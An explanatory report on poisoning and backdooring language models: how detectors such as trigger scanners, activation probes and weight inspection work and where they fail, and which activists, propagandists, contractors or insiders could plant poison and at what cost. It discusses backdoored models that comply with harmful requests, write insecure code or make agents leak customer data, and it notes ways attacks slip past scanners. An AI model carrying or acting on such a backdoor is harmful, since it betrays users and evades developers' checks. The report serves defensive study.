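A trigger is harder to recognise if the model already tends to produce the payload. On one Llama model, half of the random tokens produced harmful compliance at least 53% of the time. On one Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict, so the real trigger's first-place ranking on that model was uninformative.

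The search also assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Hostility towards one person involves no added token, and Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark. A defender who suspected the target could probably expose the attack with a few direct questions, because the strongest version on each model gave hostile answers to between 55% and 100% of prompts about that person.

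### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that avoids most of the guesswork. It uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. These often contain fragments of poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
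2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It places each candidate string before ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the answers.

The third step combines three signals. When a trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token affects the others. The answer also becomes very different from the normal one. Finally, the *entropy* of the output tends to fall. Entropy is

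$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. It is 4.6 if a hundred words are equally likely and zero if only one is possible, so a backdoor that always produces the same phrase brings it close to zero.

Microsoft tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Some repeated a hostile phrase when the trigger appeared, and others wrote insecure code.

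| Model | Payload | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from a public repository | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
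| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at the 95% confidence level). Six models are too few to show whether insecure code is harder to find than a fixed phrase. In one of the six, the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one.

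Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the search but less so of the final check. To check for the fixed phrase, they measured whether the answers to different questions became alike, and to check for insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. Another payload might need its own test.

The scanner could miss backdoors built for several goals even when it tries the right trigger. In the fixed-phrase tests, it used 27 simple questions. A jailbreak backdoor changes only the answers to harmful requests, so the trigger might have no visible effect on the answers to these questions. An agent's malicious command might appear only when the agent has tools. Random gibberish raises entropy, whereas the scanner looks for a drop, although the other two signals might still expose it. The published tests cover none of these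 payloads. Microsoft says that backdoors without a fixed output are harder to reconstruct, that the scanner needs the model's files, and that it may miss other types of backdoor.

Later tests show that the scanner relies heavily on a fixed trigger. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran it on 18 models that inserted a chosen name, or names from a chosen category, whenever they did one task, such as writing a short verse. It flagged none of them. The text it collected from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, but there was no trigger to reconstruct.

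*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests only the idea that backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. The backdoor responded to a combination of topic and tone. The model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, of which one was related to the backdoor but would not have triggered it.

A scanner may miss even a fixed trigger. Sun and colleagues also scanned four models with ordinary triggers. The scanner found the triggers in two models and extracted nothing from the other two, although their backdoors always worked. The developers of the missed models had computed the loss only on the answers, which makes a model less likely to memorise prompts and the triggers in them. This may explain the misses, but it is a guess, because Sun and colleagues warn that the models also differed in other ways.

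### Finding a bias that has no trigger

Sun and colleagues propose another check for biased content. They compare the fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 kinds of task and look for the tasks where their predictions differ most. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, the difference is

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

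Because harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, the audit searches the answers to the top three tasks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the new model's answers and none of the base model's.

The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. The attack clearly succeeded in 53 of them, and the audit named the right task for 45 of these. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

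A bias without a secret trigger is therefore detectable, but the defender needs to know roughly which tasks might be poisoned. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the audit passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. It also did worse when the clean training data covered more tasks: it identified the poisoned task for 8 of 12 models with 20 clean tasks, but for only 1 of 12 with 100. Checking the top ten tasks restored the figure to 8 but, in the original setting, flagged three of eight clean models. The method also relies on repeated wording, so it might miss a slanted tone.

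Draganov, Dur and colleagues tried simpler audits on models they had given a hidden sentiment. They asked the models directly about their preferences and had another AI system interrogate them. These methods sometimes revealed the attack, but did worse when the sentiment appeared only after a trigger.

### Probes on internal activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To build a basic one, a researcher records the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other:

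$$w = \bar h_{\text{bad}} - \bar h_{\text{good}}, \qquad s = w^{\top}h$$

The direction $w$ captures the contrast, and the score $s$ shows how far the activations $h$ for a new prompt lie in that direction.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers used probes on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes had an AUROC above 99%, including those built from generic contrasts without the trigger. It cautions that the signal might not carry over to other model families or to attackers who train against a known probe.

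Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. This is a problem when scanning a model before release, because the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It is less of a problem when monitoring a model in use, where the attacker or an unlucky user supplies the trigger. But even a very accurate probe would produce many false alarms during monitoring. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million and the probe wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand, there will be about a thousand false alarms for each real one. That many alarms might be acceptable for an agent that can respond to each one by stopping to ask the user.

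Later results are mixed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the switch. Hughes and colleagues tested a broader set of backdoors and could not recover them from directions that represented the attacker's goal, such as a model's internal direction for refusal.

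Probes need a difference between normal and poisoned activity, but not a fixed phrase or output. General degradation provides no such difference, since the poison affects every prompt. For a bias on one task, Sun and colleagues measured internal differences on three poisoned models. When the base model was the reference, these measures located the poisoned task no better than the output comparison did. When the reference was a clean model trained on the same prompts, four of the six internal measures ranked the right task first or second among the 141. But to train that clean model, a developer would already need clean answers to the poisoned prompts.

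### Reading the trigger from the weights

In November 2026, Khilar, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, described a way to find a trigger without running the suspect model. The idea is that a model trained to watch for one token must have changed the weights that read that token. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model, and let $x_k$ be the internal representation of token $k$, measured on the trusted base model. The size of the change for that token, averaged over several weight matrices, is

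$$s_k = \text{mean}\,\lVert \Delta W\, x_k\rVert$$

These raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tuned models:

$$z_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation for that token in the clean models. Suppose that one token scores 5.0 and normally scores 4.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Another scores 2.0 but normally scores 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has the larger raw score but a $z$ of only 1. The second has a $z$ of 10 and is much more suspicious.

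In all 14 ordinary backdoored models counted in the main result, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger. These models had only six different trigger phrases between them, and each model had fewer than 500 million parameters. A related test for whether a model has any backdoor flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for differences in training settings.

The method doesn't need a fixed output, since the payload in these tests was agreement with a user's mistaken answer, which produces different text for every question. It relies on the attack using a fixed phrase made of particular tokens, so it is little help against a bias on a topic or general degradation. The defender also needs the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it.

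It is unknown whether this method works on large models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Attackers who control the training and know the method can also defeat it, but those who can only add examples to a dataset have much less control over the weights.

### Goals against checks

In the table, *tested* means researchers have tried the check against this goal or something very close to it. *Argued* means the verdict follows from how the check works, and *unknown* means there is too little evidence for either. Trigger search includes Microsoft's scanner.

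| Goal | Data filters | Ordinary tests | Trigger search | Activation probes | Weight inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Tested: faulty code passes | Tested: large drops show | Argued: no trigger to find | Argued: no switch to detect | Argued: no trigger to read |
| Gibberish at a trigger | Argued: perplexity should catch it | Tested: missed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
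| Fixed phrase or insecure code at a trigger | Argued: fluent text and valid code pass | Argued: missed | Tested: 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 found | Tested: caught in 2024 | Unknown |
| Change of language at a trigger | Argued: fluent text passes | Argued: missed | Unknown | Tested: almost always caught | Unknown |
| Harmful compliance at a trigger | Argued: toxicity filters should catch it | Tested: some models leak | Tested: found in some models | Tested: goal directions did not recover it | Unknown |
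| Agreement with mistakes at a trigger | Unknown | Tested: missed | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: 14 of 14 found in small models |
| Biased content without a secret trigger | Tested: subtle bias passes | Tested: averages barely move | Tested: 0 of 18 found | Tested: no better than comparing outputs | Argued: no phrase to read |
| Malicious action by an agent at a trigger | Tested: too much poison remains | Tested: missed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
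| Theft of training data | Tested: mostly missed | Tested: missed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

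## Who would pursue each goal, and what could they reach?

The people who campaign most openly to poison language models want to make them worse at everything. That seems to take more poison than any other goal, and these campaigners can reach only the public web. A contractor who writes example answers could plant a backdoor with much less poison, but may not want to. An attack becomes likely only when someone has both a goal and access that suits it.

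### Activists and general degradation

Poison Fountain began in January 2026 and is the source of the faulty code and text that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran through data filters. On the project's website, its members say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism reported that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and that these links lead data-collecting programs to an almost endless supply of poisoned text. A person involved told the news site The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. If so, some might have access to training data through their jobs, but the public campaign relies on the web.

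The project seems to rest partly on a misreading of the study by Souly and colleagues. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, quoting The Register, reports that the study inspired the project and says the study showed that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. Those documents actually planted the gibberish backdoor, according to Anthropic, which took part in the study.

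General degradation would need far more material. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of a pretraining set of 6 trillion tokens, that would take 6 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, whereas 250 such pages would make up about 0.000004% of the set. The true threshold is uncertain. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a kind of experiment that mixes gibberish into pretraining text at several rates and compares the resulting models, on clean text, with one trained without gibberish. Poison Fountain's code could have a different effect from gibberish, because it resembles the ordinary bugs already in public code. There is no public evidence that the campaign has made any model worse.

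Another campaign has had a visible effect, though probably not through training. The Reddit group r/poisonai, also created in January 2026, posts invented news for AI systems to repeat. In June, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies, as one of the group's hoaxes claimed. But AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes the model as having "absorbed" the story, and an AI-generated explanation in OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) refers to poisoned training data.

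But according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer cited a fake news article alongside an unrelated ABC News report, so the feature had probably found the hoax while searching the web for an answer. The timing also supports this, because the hoax dated Trump's death to 7 June and the OECD's record is from 25 June, which leaves very little time to collect data, train a model and release it. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

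Some activists can succeed without damaging a model. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes the Reddit group's mission as showing how readily AI systems present falsehoods as facts, and a single embarrassing answer does that. Stuff (2026) published a comparison of data poisoning with older workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. An activist who sees poisoning that way might be satisfied with making developers spend more on filtering.

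### Propaganda and belief manipulation

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, many more than human readers seem likely to want. Researchers suspect that the articles are really aimed at AI systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of 450 answers. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of which imitated a user trying to spread the claim.

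Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this interpretation in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references appeared in answers to questions about which reliable sources had published little. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that gaps in available information explained the references better than successful manipulation of the models. The choice of questions could account for much of the difference between the two audits.

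Neither audit could separate what a chatbot had learned in training from what it had found by searching. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, treats NewsGuard's work as evidence about searching. DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, the opening sentence of known articles to see whether it would complete them.

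| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Could Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article on a false "biolabs" story by RT, a Russian state outlet | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Pages without their text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Almost word for word |
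| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 articles by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Mostly too recent to test |

Chance and web design strongly influenced the results. Glassbridge's news pages, unlike its press releases, load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive saved the news pages without their text. The Russian pages were readable, but Meta may have filtered them out before training Llama.

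DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. A base model that can finish an article was very probably trained on it, but the model could also finish a fact-check of the same article. Neither ability determines what a chatbot would tell a user who asked about biolabs.

The amount of Pravda material is also small. Even if all 40,000 articles appeared in one monthly release of Common Crawl, which has about 2 billion items, they would make up 0.002% of it. For belief manipulation, though, Pravda's share of the text on a particular subject matters more. Pravda could plausibly influence what a model says about a claim that nobody else discusses, while having very little effect on what it says about a well-covered war. A chatbot that searches the web is also most likely to find Pravda when asked about claims that nobody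 else discusses.

### Why both groups mostly reach pretraining

Activists and propagandists publish web pages, which crawlers collect as raw text for pretraining. A false article has no obvious place among the prompts, answers and comparisons used in post-training. To affect the finished chatbot, the article must be crawled, pass filtering and influence the model during pretraining, and that influence must then survive post-training.

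*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HalfLife, a method for measuring how much planted text survives crawling, text extraction and filtering. It also tests how the surviving text affects instruction-tuned models. It notes that earlier work focused on sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining set.

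Older cost estimates made web poisoning look very cheap. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They also estimated that an attacker could have poisoned about 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles by editing them just before the site's scheduled snapshots, leaving editors too little time to revert the changes.

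Those prices are for datasets as they were in 2022, and maintainers can block both attacks, for example by checking that files have not changed or by taking snapshots at random times. Even in 2022, poisoning 0.01% of the data might have been plenty to plant a backdoor but was probably far too little to degrade a model generally.

### Who can reach post-training data

Contractors and annotators have the most direct access among outsiders. Suppose 40 annotators equally split the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons used in the experiments on preference data, about 1,063 each. Two dishonest annotators would control 5% of the data, enough for the jailbreak backdoor of Rando and Tramèr. Twenty would be needed to make the model harmful without a trigger by flipping a random half of the labels.

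Having several people label each pair would make the backdoor much harder to plant. If three randomly chosen annotators vote on every pair, the chance that both dishonest ones are among the three is

$$\frac{\binom{38}{1}}{\binom{40}{3}} = \frac{38}{9880} \approx 0.4\%$$

They would then control about 164 pairs instead of 2,127. On other pairs with the trigger, the honest majority would usually mark the refusal as better, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger.

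Anyone can upload a public dataset, but an attacker who does so depends on a developer choosing it. Developers do use such datasets, and *Rufus-Air* took answers unchanged from 17 of them. In *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up*, an unverified report, the writer claims to have left a dataset with a backdoor on Hugging Face for six months. The writer also copied reassuring words such as "cleaned" from other datasets' descriptions, and says that the site had no way to warn people who had downloaded the data. Even if all this is true, it doesn't show that anyone trained an important model on the dataset.

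Ordinary users can reach preference data if a developer trains on their votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks a model to choose at random between a false answer and a harmless one, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. After the researchers trained on these votes, the model became more likely to give the false answer to other people. This attack suits belief manipulation because the user doesn't have to write training data and the effect needs no trigger. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting how much each account contributes.

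Website owners can reach post-training through agent traces, as in the poisoned-environment attacks of Boisvert and colleagues. The more traces a developer collects from the open web, the more its post-training is exposed to outsiders, as pretraining already is.

Insiders can potentially reach everything, but they also have simpler options than poisoning. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research model's training jobs, and it did not describe any data poisoning. In May 2025, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok had made it give a particular response on a political topic. That change required no training of the model, but the company could undo it quickly.

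### A backdoor for under $100

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor in an open model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that she first trained the model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when told to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. The flaw also appeared in subjects the examples had not covered, and larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

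Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning, which made her task much easier than slipping ten examples into someone else's training data. She could choose the model, the other data and the training settings, and she didn't have to put the model through any later training. The $100 also doesn't cover persuading people to use the altered model. The experiment is good evidence that someone who republishes an open model can cheaply plant a backdoor in it, but it provides little evidence about the security of a developer's own pipeline.

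The attacker had the same control in similar demonstrations. Antipov also describes a model that David Kaplan of the company Origin built to steal data during drug-development work and send it out with an email tool. The five models in AISLE's experiment added their extra line every time they changed the Linux kernel.

### Attempts and confirmed damage

No confirmed poisoning of a major developer's post-training data is publicly known. Similarly, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) reports no public evidence that any widely used open model has been deliberately poisoned. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would probably go unnoticed and a developer who found one might not announce it.

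| Goal | Who might want it | Laboratory demonstration | Attempted campaign | Confirmed damage through training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Activists, saboteurs | Wrong reference answers lowered mathematics scores | Poison Fountain | None known |
| Belief manipulation | States, brands, political groups | False claims survived SFT and DPO | Pravda network, if researchers are right about its aim | Llama memorised propaganda, but nobody has shown that this changed a chatbot's answers |
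| Jailbreak at a trigger | People who want forbidden help | Many experiments | None known | None known |
| Malicious action or data theft | Criminals, intelligence services | Many experiments | None known that relied on poisoned training data | None known |

Criminals have attacked users of open models, but the known cases didn't depend on what a model had learned. Besides the altered chat templates described earlier, Rapid7 found ordinary malware hidden in model files uploaded to Hugging Face. The malware fetched and ran a script from the attacker's server, regardless of how the model had been trained.

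### Do capable attackers want the easy goals?

Triggered gibberish is among the easiest payloads to plant, but few capable attackers have an obvious use for it. Most criminals would gain nothing from it, though a website owner might want it to repel chatbots, and a state might want it to disable a rival's system in a crisis.

A jailbreak backdoor has clearer uses. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the study by Souly and colleagues, told Fortune (2025) that one of his worries was a model that drops its safety training when it detects a certain sequence of words. But the backdoor's value depends on how hard the model is to jailbreak with prompts alone, because an attacker who can get the same answer by rewording a question has no reason to infiltrate a contractor.

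States and companies that want to shape opinion can also influence the pages that chatbots find when searching, which is easier than poisoning. Research covered in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* found that 13 words of text on a site such as Reddit could often change an agent's output. The effect is immediate, and the attacker can check it by asking the chatbot a question. Poisoned training data might take months to show any effect, but it could still work when a chatbot doesn't search, and blocking a website would not remove the effect.

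The most valuable goal for criminals and intelligence services is also one of those that require fewer poisoned examples. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, about a hundred were enough to make an agent leak customers' data. The difficulty is getting those examples into the training data of a model that the intended victims will use. An intelligence service could spend years placing someone at a contractor, which most criminals couldn't afford, but either could put up a web page and wait for a developer's agent to visit it.
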